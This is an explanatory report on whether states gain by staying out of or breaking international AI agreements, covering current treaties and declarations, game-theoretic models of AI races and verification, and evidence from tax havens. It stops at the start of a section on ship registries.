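# Whether states gain by ignoring international AI rules, and how AI treaties could be enforced

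## What international rules on AI exist, and who has joined them?

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are the treaties, standards and declarations through which governments try to steer how people build and use AI across borders. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and no world government can make the others join. A state with weak rules may therefore hope to gain from other states' caution. AI companies might move there, and its own laboratories might work faster or save the cost of safety tests. Whether that hope is realistic depends partly on how much the international rules require, and as of December 2026 they require fairly little. The main treaty on AI has one of the five ratifications it needs, and most other agreements between governments are statements of intent.

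### Treaties, standards, declarations and domestic laws

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A government usually joins in two steps: it signs to signal that it means to join, and later ratifies to give its formal consent to be bound, which often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. States that have formally accepted the treaty are parties, and all others are non-parties, including those that have only signed. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not yet bound by the treaty's terms.

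A technical standard is a specification that experts write, usually through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Organisations have to follow it only if a law or contract requires it.

Leaders who sign a political declaration endorse shared aims but have no legal duty to pursue them. The statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 is one such declaration, and its signatories include China, France and India (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

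Finally, a domestic law can apply to foreign firms without their home governments' consent. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU.

### Staying out, breaking the rules and getting caught

Suppose a treaty capped the amount of computing used to train an AI model. A state that stayed out of the treaty could lawfully exceed the cap. If a party exceeded it, that would be a covert breach if it used a hidden data centre and an open breach if it acted in plain view. Most treaties also let a party withdraw after giving notice, and it could then lawfully exceed the cap.

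Verification means checking whether a state does what it agreed to do. Enforcement means ensuring that a state loses more than it gains by breaking an agreement or staying out of it. Inspectors might find a hidden data centre, but inspections don't help when a state breaks the agreement openly or never joined it. In those two cases, the outcome depends on what other states are willing to do about conduct they can already see.

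### The technology in question

Most proposals for stricter rules concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems on huge amounts of data, which takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. The compute comes from AI chips, specialised processors that companies install in large numbers in data centres.

The usual measure of a training run is its count of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is

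FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers can draw a line in these units, and the EU has done so: its AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

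Frontier AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software for the bank's engineers can find the same flaw for a thief. Because the same model can be both useful and dangerous, a treaty cannot simply ban the dangerous models and allow the useful ones.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it (Council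 of Europe, 2024).

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has not yet entered into force. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register listed signatures from 20 states and the EU (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Fifteen of those states belong to the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Four more ratifications are needed, and at least three must come from Council of Europe member states because the EU is not one. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force only on 1 April 2027. Some web pages wrongly claim that it took effect in November 2025, before anyone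 had ratified it.

China is not on the list, but it is not eligible to sign. Only Council of Europe members, the EU, and non-member states that helped draft the convention may sign it, and China took no part in the drafting. It could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it. Some states are outside a treaty because they have not been allowed to join, so absence does not always mean that a state is holding out for an advantage.

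A party to the treaty must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take measures against them. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and must be able to complain to an authority. A party must also try to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must consider whether to ban some uses.

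These duties are real, but they don't cover most of what worries governments about frontier AI. The exemptions listed by the Council of Europe cover all of national defence, so a government could ratify the convention and still train a powerful military model. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. Research and development is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, each party may either apply the treaty's provisions directly or take other measures to the same end. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway chose to apply the provisions directly, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

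A party that breaks the Council of Europe's convention faces few consequences. It must report on its own conduct to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the parties' representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also give a domestic body the independence and powers to oversee compliance. If another party complains, the two must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention contains no international inspections, fines or trade measures. Its closest provision to a sanction lets the Conference restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's statute, not for breaching the convention. A party can leave with between three and four months' notice.

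A state gains little by staying out of this treaty. The treaty does not limit how powerful an AI system its parties may build, so a state that stays out avoids only some reporting and domestic procedure.

### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that China had proposed a year earlier. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China's foreign minister signed on its behalf, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended.

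Neither China nor any of the six countries Stan names has signed the Council of Europe convention. This may partly reflect a world splitting into two camps, but of those seven states only Serbia, as a Council of Europe member, was free to sign both.

What WAICO's members owe one another is less clear. China describes the purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI. Stan reports no limits on what members may develop, no inspections and no penalties. It also reports no ratifications, so the agreement is best described as signed, with its entry into force unconfirmed. Agreements of this type usually commit states to joining a body and paying for it. Members would probably have to negotiate any restraints on their AI programmes separately.

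### The Finnish and Norwegian call

In September 2026, Norway and Finland asked leaders to sign a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It appeared on 21 September with signatures from the President of the European Commission and from leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The appeal remains open to others.

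The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and countries in every region should have access to the expertise needed to evaluate AI.
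- UN member states should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross agreed thresholds of capability.

A declaration cannot make testing "mandatory". Each government would have to pass a law, and a signatory that never does so breaks no legal duty. The third request is the most ambitious. The proposed institution would help states check on one another and would call a meeting if something alarming happened, but the appeal includes no proposal for what the meeting should do to a state that carried on regardless.

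Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. A country that has not signed may still want international rules. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that every region should develop its own computing power and AI models, and be able to scrutinise the systems it uses. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), he asked for closer international cooperation on AI in space, defence and cybersecurity, and said in the same speech that France meant to take part in the race to build frontier AI. Because France wants both oversight and a place in the race, it has some reason to be selective about the rules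 it accepts.

### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

The United Nations (UN) is the only forum for AI governance that includes nearly every state. Its wide membership has some value, because most countries have had no part in the smaller initiatives. A 2024 UN report, cited in Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025), found that 118 countries were in none of the significant international AI initiatives and only seven, all from the developed world, were in every one. That count predates WAICO and would be different now. In July 2026 the UN convened its 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) places among several summits held within about six weeks.

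Guterres wants these talks to produce something firmer. Xinhua reports that in September 2026 he called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He cannot compel anyone to act on this, and no such framework exists yet for states to join or break.

Some proposals would start smaller. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Other proposals include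 draft treaties to restrict superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He said he meant to encourage AI rather than hold it back, although Xinhua reports that he also promised to watch it closely and to keep America's lead safely and responsibly. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, under the previous president. Ratifying a treaty normally requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and this administration seems unlikely to ask for it.

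China, by contrast, presents itself as a supporter of global governance. It signed the Paris summit statement in 2025, and it proposed and now hosts WAICO. This support has so far required little of China, because the summit statement is not binding and WAICO has no reported power to inspect Chinese laboratories. By 22 September, neither China nor the United States had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for outside testing. Although the two governments talk about international rules in opposite ways, neither has yet agreed to let foreign inspectors examine its frontier AI.

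## What could a state gain by staying out or by cheating?

How much a state gains by refusing a rule depends on what the rule requires. A state gains little by staying out of the Council of Europe convention. It could gain more by refusing a treaty that capped training runs or required outside tests before release, because such a treaty would be far more burdensome to obey. No treaty in force does either, so every estimate of the gain is partly a guess about rules that governments have not yet written.

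### Which states could gain what

A state with looser rules could attract investment, lower costs and develop AI faster. Its armed forces might get better AI than their rivals. The state could also free-ride, benefiting as other states' caution makes the world safer without accepting the same limits itself.

| Possible gain | Small host country | Middle-sized developer | Leading power |
|---|---|---|---|
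| Investment | The main prize | Mostly a matter of keeping its own companies at home | Small, since the companies are already there |
| Lower costs | Small, with few developers to benefit | Largest for young companies with little money | Small next to what its companies spend on chips |
| Speed | Goes to the foreign tenants | Could narrow the gap with the leaders | Could protect or extend a lead |
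| Military advantage | Very little | Some, in particular weapons or cyber operations | Potentially the largest gain, and the most disputed |
| Free-riding | Nearly complete, since others' restraint hardly depends on it | Partial | Very little, since its refusal may end others' restraint |

A small host country, such as one with cheap electricity and no frontier developer, would gain mostly money. It might tax a data centre whose owner wants to do something that a treaty's parties forbid, much as tax havens and lax shipping registries collect fees. But the trained model belongs to the company, which can copy it abroad and leave.

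A country with a middle-sized AI industry, such as France, has companies of its own to protect. France wants both oversight and a place in the frontier race. Looser rules at home might help such a country catch up, but its companies would still have to follow other countries' rules to sell there.

A leading power has the most to gain from speed if advanced AI brings military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that it would. (They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) Dominance may require being many steps ahead, and they see several ways for a rival to prevent such a lead. Spies can steal models, because AI companies cannot yet keep out the best state hackers, and a desperate rival could sabotage or bomb a data centre. They grant that AI which speeds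 up its own development might open a wide gap quickly, but they think the same speed would make it more likely that nobody controls the result. They acknowledge that their arguments are not conclusive, and a government that expects AI to bring dominance may race for it anyway.

One reason to expect states to violate an agreement, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is that the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to its developers, while the catastrophic risks fall on all of humanity.

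### When a secret breach pays

Suppose a state has joined a treaty and is thinking about breaking it in secret. Cheating pays when

G > p × q × (S + L),

where G is the gain from cheating, p is the chance that other states detect the breach, q is the chance that a penalty follows detection, S is what the penalty costs the cheater, and L is the value of the membership benefits it would lose.

Let G = 10 and S + L = 20, in the same unit, and let p = 0.6. If other states punish half of the breaches they detect (q = 0.5), the expected loss from cheating is 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 = 6, which is less than G, so the state gains by cheating. If they punish nine in ten (q = 0.9), the expected loss is 10.8, and the state does better by complying. The threshold is a q of about 0.83. Inspectors detect the same share of breaches in both cases, and only the willingness of other governments to act on their findings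 changes.

Companies can make the same calculation about domestic law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the illustrative example of an Indian company that could save 100 million rupees a year by ignoring data protection rules, but would risk a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. On these figures, the company should comply if the combined chance of a breach, its detection and a sanction exceeds about 3%. Detection is the weak point in this case, because an Indian regulator that finds a violation has the legal power to fine the company. No treaty body has that kind of power over a state, so between states the weaker point may be the chance that a detected violation is punished.

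A harsher penalty raises S but may lower q, because it usually also does more harm to the states imposing it, so they may hesitate. L is close to zero if a treaty gives its members nothing that outsiders lack. The condition also assumes that the cheater keeps all of G after detection, which overstates the gain from cheating if other states can halt the programme or catch up with it.

### When staying out pays

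Because staying out is visible, the chance of detection drops out of the condition. The state forgoes the membership benefits for certain, and other states may or may not impose costs on outsiders. It also suffers some of the harm that its own refusal causes. Staying out therefore pays when

G > L + q × S + h × H,

where S is now the cost of measures against non-parties, q is the chance that other states take them, H is the extra harm the world can expect from the refusal, and h is the share of that harm that falls on the state itself.

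Keep G at 10, split the earlier 20 into L = 4 and S = 16, and let H = 50. If nobody penalises outsiders, a small country that bears 1% of the harm faces a cost of 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 and does better outside. It would join only if the chance of penalties rose above about one in three. A large power that bears 20% of the harm faces a cost of 14 and does better inside, even with no penalties at all. (Its G may of course be much bigger than 10.)

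The share h suits harms spread across countries, such as cybercrime or accidents. It works less well for a loss of control over AI that ruined every country, because a small state would lose everything, just as a large one would. The small state's refusal would still have little effect on the odds of such a disaster, unless the disaster started in a data centre it hosts. The condition for a secret breach should include the same harm term.

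### A race with no treaty

Both conditions treat other states' behaviour as fixed, but a rival may respond to a breach by racing too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of that response. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A weaker team can therefore raise its chance of winning by taking more risk. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

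If all n teams know one another's capabilities, and µ is no larger than e, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ / (e × (n + 1)).

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the chance of disaster in the model is 67%. With five teams, it is 83%. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to 42%. These figures are properties of the model, not forecasts. The winner takes more care when its lead is larger, up to full safety. Its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e.

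In the model, the race is safer when teams know less. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with two teams falls from 67% to 50%, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This weakens the case for using openness to calm a race, although the model doesn't include any agreement that openness could help enforce.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

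Catastrophe in that model is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this limit and get a more hopeful answer. They study a moratorium on superintelligence, which remains a proposal, as a game between a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state either races or pauses. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- Δ, the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard.
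- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all).
- C, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. C can exceed 1.
- σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A high σ makes a lead count for less.
- s, the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing winner thus has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

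If both states choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant. A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost, B = (1 − s) / σ. The appendix derives two thresholds for each state. It prefers to pause, if its rival is pausing, when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1,

and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

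C ≥ [s × W / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × R − 1.

R is the rival's chance of winning when both sides choose the same policy. The higher R is, the worse a catastrophe must be before a state will hold back.

If two equal states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1, then R = 0.5 and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. When both states put C below 1.6, each races whatever the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When both put C above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). When both put C between the thresholds, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race (Trust). Diplomacy and inspections could matter a great deal in this range, because neither state wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word.

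More uncertainty helps, because a state that doubts it can win the sprint has less reason to start one. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

### The leader pauses and the laggard races

The fourth outcome, Subversion, needs a clear gap between the states. Let Δ = 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before, and let both states put C at 2. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues then give these results:

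| Choices | Laggard's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Value to frontrunner | Value to laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 12% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | 38% | 6% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Frontrunner races, laggard pauses | 3% | 15% | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Both race | 12% | 15% | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The frontrunner does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and racing would mostly add a risk of ruining its victory. The laggard knows this and races, because racing triples its chance of winning. In this dangerous form of free-riding, the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution.

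Two equally frightened states can therefore behave differently, and warning the laggard about the risk may not be enough. With this gap, the laggard would pause only if it put C above about 3.6. But the laggard gains only 0.09 by racing while the frontrunner loses 0.37, so if the two states' scales are comparable, the frontrunner could pay the laggard to pause and still come out ahead. Sharing the benefits of a safe win would also work, since at C = 2 the laggard would pause once the winner's advantage fell below about 0.66.

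Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, suggests that a leader could wait longer for such a bargain than its lead implies. In his scenario the follower is six months behind, but 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. It has fewer of these ideas to draw on as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, nearly as far as a joint pause of the same length (27%). A joint pause can safely last longer, however, and one of 24 months cuts the chance to 7%. These percentages assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the follower also completes its programme, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

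### How far to trust these models

The 15% risk is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys, including one in which at least 38% of researchers gave a 10% chance or more to an extremely bad outcome. This figure, 1 − s in the model, sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. With a 5% risk instead of 15%, the lower threshold for equal states rises from about 1.6 to 2.9. A more serious weakness is that a state that pauses can still win in the formulas, with perfect safety, so the model describes slow and careful development better than it describes a ban.

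Two players may be too few for the model. Roussel and colleagues justify the number by saying that few states have the computing power and talent, and they expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most of those were surely far from the frontier, but the number of serious competitors may not stay at two. The model also limits states to racing or pausing, while a real government can slow down, or keep going and spend more on safety.

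States act on their own estimates of C, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived risk is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it does not show that any government puts C above the threshold for a pause. President Trump's speech to the UN in September 2026 points the other way, at least for the United States.

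Even states that judge the risk correctly might not act on that judgment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. Players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and tended to take more when they were behind. The analysis of who was ahead was exploratory, and players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about how governments would act when facing a shared catastrophe. Its results are still consistent with the idea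 that those who fall behind race because they are losing.

### The advantage of breaking first

If two states do agree to hold back, the temptation to cheat depends on how much the first to break the agreement would gain before the other reacts. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on security features built into AI chips, put this in one line. Cooperation is stable when

V × (1 − D) × F < 1.

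V is the value of winning a race, relative to keeping the agreement. D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and F is the chance that the first to defect wins it. Losing counts as zero. With V = 1.5 and D = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as F stays below 0.74. With V = 2, F must stay below 0.56, so even a small head start would break it. If D exceeds 1 − 1/V, which is a third when V = 1.5, cheating never pays. (The paper prints this limit as 1/V, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

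The same test applies to joining. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning scores 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so it stays out. If it put the risk of catastrophe at 20% instead of 10%, it would score 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96 and join. Aarne and Petrie add that a state that is behind could offer concessions to persuade a reluctant leading state to join.

Verification can raise or lower F. If chips could report what they were computing, a technology that is still only a proposal, each side could see the other break the limits and respond at once, so F would stay near one half. If the chips also blocked forbidden computations, a state that secretly found a way around the block could race ahead while its rivals' chips remained restricted. Aarne and Petrie conclude that reporting alone would probably be more stable. But it would leave every state with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the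 agreement collapsed, a very fast race could follow.

Gan estimates how likely detection must be to deter cheating on an agreement. In his example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that nobody answers is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. Successful cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 over the pause, but if the other side finds out in time, the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, a difference of 2.2. A detection chance of 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%, is enough to deter cheating. That threshold is low, but a state that cheated anyway at that level of detection would still succeed 68% of the time.

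The monitoring needed to deter cheating increases over time. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme catches up faster the later it starts. It would take 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in. Inspectors would then have less time to find it and would need better monitoring, which costs more. After 18.9 months the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating, and the agreement fails even though neither has advanced. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. Agreements are harder to sustain between countries with similar computing power. A follower six months behind with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much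 monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the dates.

This game leaves out the risks of openness. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. For example, inspectors who count a state's chips also learn where they are.

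Fear of catastrophe can also weaken the threat behind an agreement. In Gan's example, the follower doesn't cheat because the leader would respond by restarting its own programme. But when he replaces the example's mild risks with an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable. In the condition for a secret breach, great danger can therefore push q towards zero.

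### Why large agreements are hard when they matter most

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, found a similar problem among larger groups of states. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) concluded that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource and no outside power enforces the terms. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows why with a simple game. If z countries cooperate, each of them receives d × z − c, and each country that does not cooperate receives b × z. The cost of cooperating is c, and each cooperating country adds d to the payoff of every country that cooperates and b to the payoff of every country that does not.

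Suppose five countries play with b = d = 3 and c = 4. If all five cooperate, each receives 11. A country that leaves receives 12. The other four could punish it by ending their own cooperation, but they would then receive nothing. If they continue without it, they still receive 8 each, so they continue, and the country that left keeps its gain. Other countries can then leave for the same reason, until only two still cooperate. Those two receive 2 each, and the three free-riders receive 6 each.

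Full cooperation among N countries can last only if N ≤ (b + c) / d. With b = d = 1 and c = 149, as many as 150 countries can sustain it, but each gains only 1. With the payoffs of the five-country example, 150 countries would each gain 446 from full cooperation, but no more than two can sustain it. When cooperation is very valuable, the remaining members will not give it up to punish one deserter, and potential deserters know this.

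Barrett also argues that a treaty strong enough to stop states from staying out will stop breaches without further measures, because the worst a party can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left. But his model assumes that every state can see what the others do. A state could hide a data centre, so an AI treaty would have to deter secret breaches separately.

Barrett's result assumes that countries are identical and that nobody can be excluded from the benefit. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, got around the free-riding problem by threatening to restrict trade with non-parties. Cooperation may also be easier if only two states could train frontier AI, because two is the only group size that can always sustain full cooperation in Barrett's model. But many more countries could host the data centres, and a treaty that depended on all of them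 would face the free-riding problem in full.

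## Have countries with lax rules gained in other fields?

The international rules on AI are too new, and mostly too weak, for anyone to have measured what a country gains by ignoring them. In taxation and shipping, regulatory havens have long attracted a great deal of business by having looser rules than other places. Economists have also looked for havens in polluting industry, and have studied how investment changed when the EU tightened its data protection rules. The evidence of a lasting gain is much weaker in those two fields.

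### Tax havens

A tax haven offers foreign investors very low tax rates. Companies open factories and offices there, but they also move profits there on paper. For example, a company might have its subsidiary in the haven own a patent and its other subsidiaries pay to use it, so that the profit appears where the tax is low.

In *Do Tax Havens Flourish?*, Hines (2005) compared growth in tax havens with growth worldwide from 1982 to 1999. Output per person grew by 3.3% a year in the 17 havens with data, against 1.4% for the world. Over the whole period, it grew by about 74% in the havens and 27% worldwide. Paper profits can inflate a haven's output, so Hines also used a measure that excludes the profits of foreign-owned firms, and the gap barely changed (3.0% against 1.4%). The gap was narrower in World Bank data covering 22 havens, at 2.6% against 1.7%. The havens' governments also did well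 despite low tax rates. Income taxes from American firms alone equalled 3% of an average haven's output in 1999, compared with 0.6% across all countries.

The contribution of low taxes to this growth is harder to determine. After adjusting for population and initial income, havens grew 2.3 percentage points a year faster than other countries, or 1.5 points with more flexible controls. Hines points out that countries choose to become havens, so other policies that go with that choice may explain part of the difference. All the havens in the sample were already havens in 1982, which rules out comparing a country before and after it cut its taxes. Growth also varied widely among havens, from more than 5% a year in Ireland and Singapore to 0.1% in Panama and −0.4% in Jordan. The average for havens is probably too high because it leaves out Lebanon and Liberia, which both had civil wars in those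 years, for lack of data.

Only about 15% of countries are tax havens, even though being one can pay well. *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006) gives two main reasons. The first is size. A small country has little to gain from taxing foreign investors, because they will go elsewhere rather than bear the cost. Only 8 of the 39 havens in the data had more than a million people.

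The second reason is the quality of government. Dharmapala and Hines averaged ratings of political stability, the rule of law, corruption, accountability and government effectiveness into an index on which the world average is about 0. Havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13. For a typical country with under a million people, the estimated chance of being a haven is 24% at an index score of 0 (Brazil's level in 2004) and 63% at a score of 1 (Portugal's).

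They also split 60 countries into a better-governed half and a worse-governed half and looked at American investment in each. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower went with about 7% more investment. In the other half, the figure was under 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is probably because investors give less weight to a low tax rate if the government might raise it later or seize their assets.

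Good government might be a result of haven wealth instead of a cause of haven status. To test this, Dharmapala and Hines used the origins of each country's legal system, which usually long predate modern taxes, to isolate the part of governance that haven wealth could not have produced. They still found a link between good government and haven status, though the journal version, Dharmapala and Hines (2009), is more cautious and calls it an association.

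Other countries' treasuries bore most of the harm. Desai, Foley and Hines, in *Economic Effects of Regional Tax Havens*, found that when a multinational owned a haven subsidiary, its subsidiaries in nearby ordinary countries paid less tax, as if their tax rate had fallen by 20.8%. But those subsidiaries also grew faster, so the neighbours lost revenue and may have gained some business. (Hines is an author of all three studies, which makes them less independent than they look.)

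### How other states responded to tax havens

The first serious response was mild. In 1998 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, began a campaign against harmful tax practices. By 2004, 33 jurisdictions outside the OECD had promised to share more information but could keep their low tax rates.

The global minimum tax, which began in 2024, targets low tax rates directly. Governments write its common rules into their own law, so it does not bind states that decline to adopt it. It covers multinational groups with revenues above €750 million. If such a group pays less than 15% on its profits in a country, it owes extra tax to bring the rate up to 15%.

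Suppose a group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring a deduction for real local activity, the top-up to 15% is €10 million. The haven can collect this money itself. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, and if that country does not either, other countries where the group operates can. The group pays €15 million in every case, so the haven gains nothing by keeping its rate at 5%.

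Havens have therefore started charging the tax, and several are earning more than before. According to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026), Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) collects reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. Guernsey's treasury lead told the *Financial Times* that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. Those staying may value the island for more than its tax rate, or may have nowhere cheaper to go because they would owe the top-up elsewhere too.

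More than 60 jurisdictions apply the global minimum tax rules. The OECD estimates that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts, according to a news report carried by WDEZ, an American radio station. An OECD paper, *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, and the OECD reported no measurable fall in investment or employment in 2024. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* objects that this conclusion is premature, which is fair because companies plan large investments years ahead.

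The United States has since negotiated an exemption from much of the system. Under a January 2026 deal among 147 countries, American groups are exempt from both cross-border top-up taxes, the one that a parent company's home country collects and the one that other countries collect. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) explains that the exemption recognises America's own minimum tax rules. The accounting network RSM notes that no other country qualified when the deal was announced.

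Havens may still charge American groups the local top-up, but if they stop, no other country can collect it under these rules. In the example above, a haven could now offer an American company up to €10 million of relief, minus whatever the United States took under its own rules. *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking*, by Fair Tax Mark, which campaigns for companies to pay more tax, estimates that the minimum tax will raise 25–30% less than earlier forecasts. The OECD has promised a review by 2029. Regfollower reports that the review will check whether countries are applying the local top-ups and whether companies are restructuring to shift profits.

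### Open ship registries

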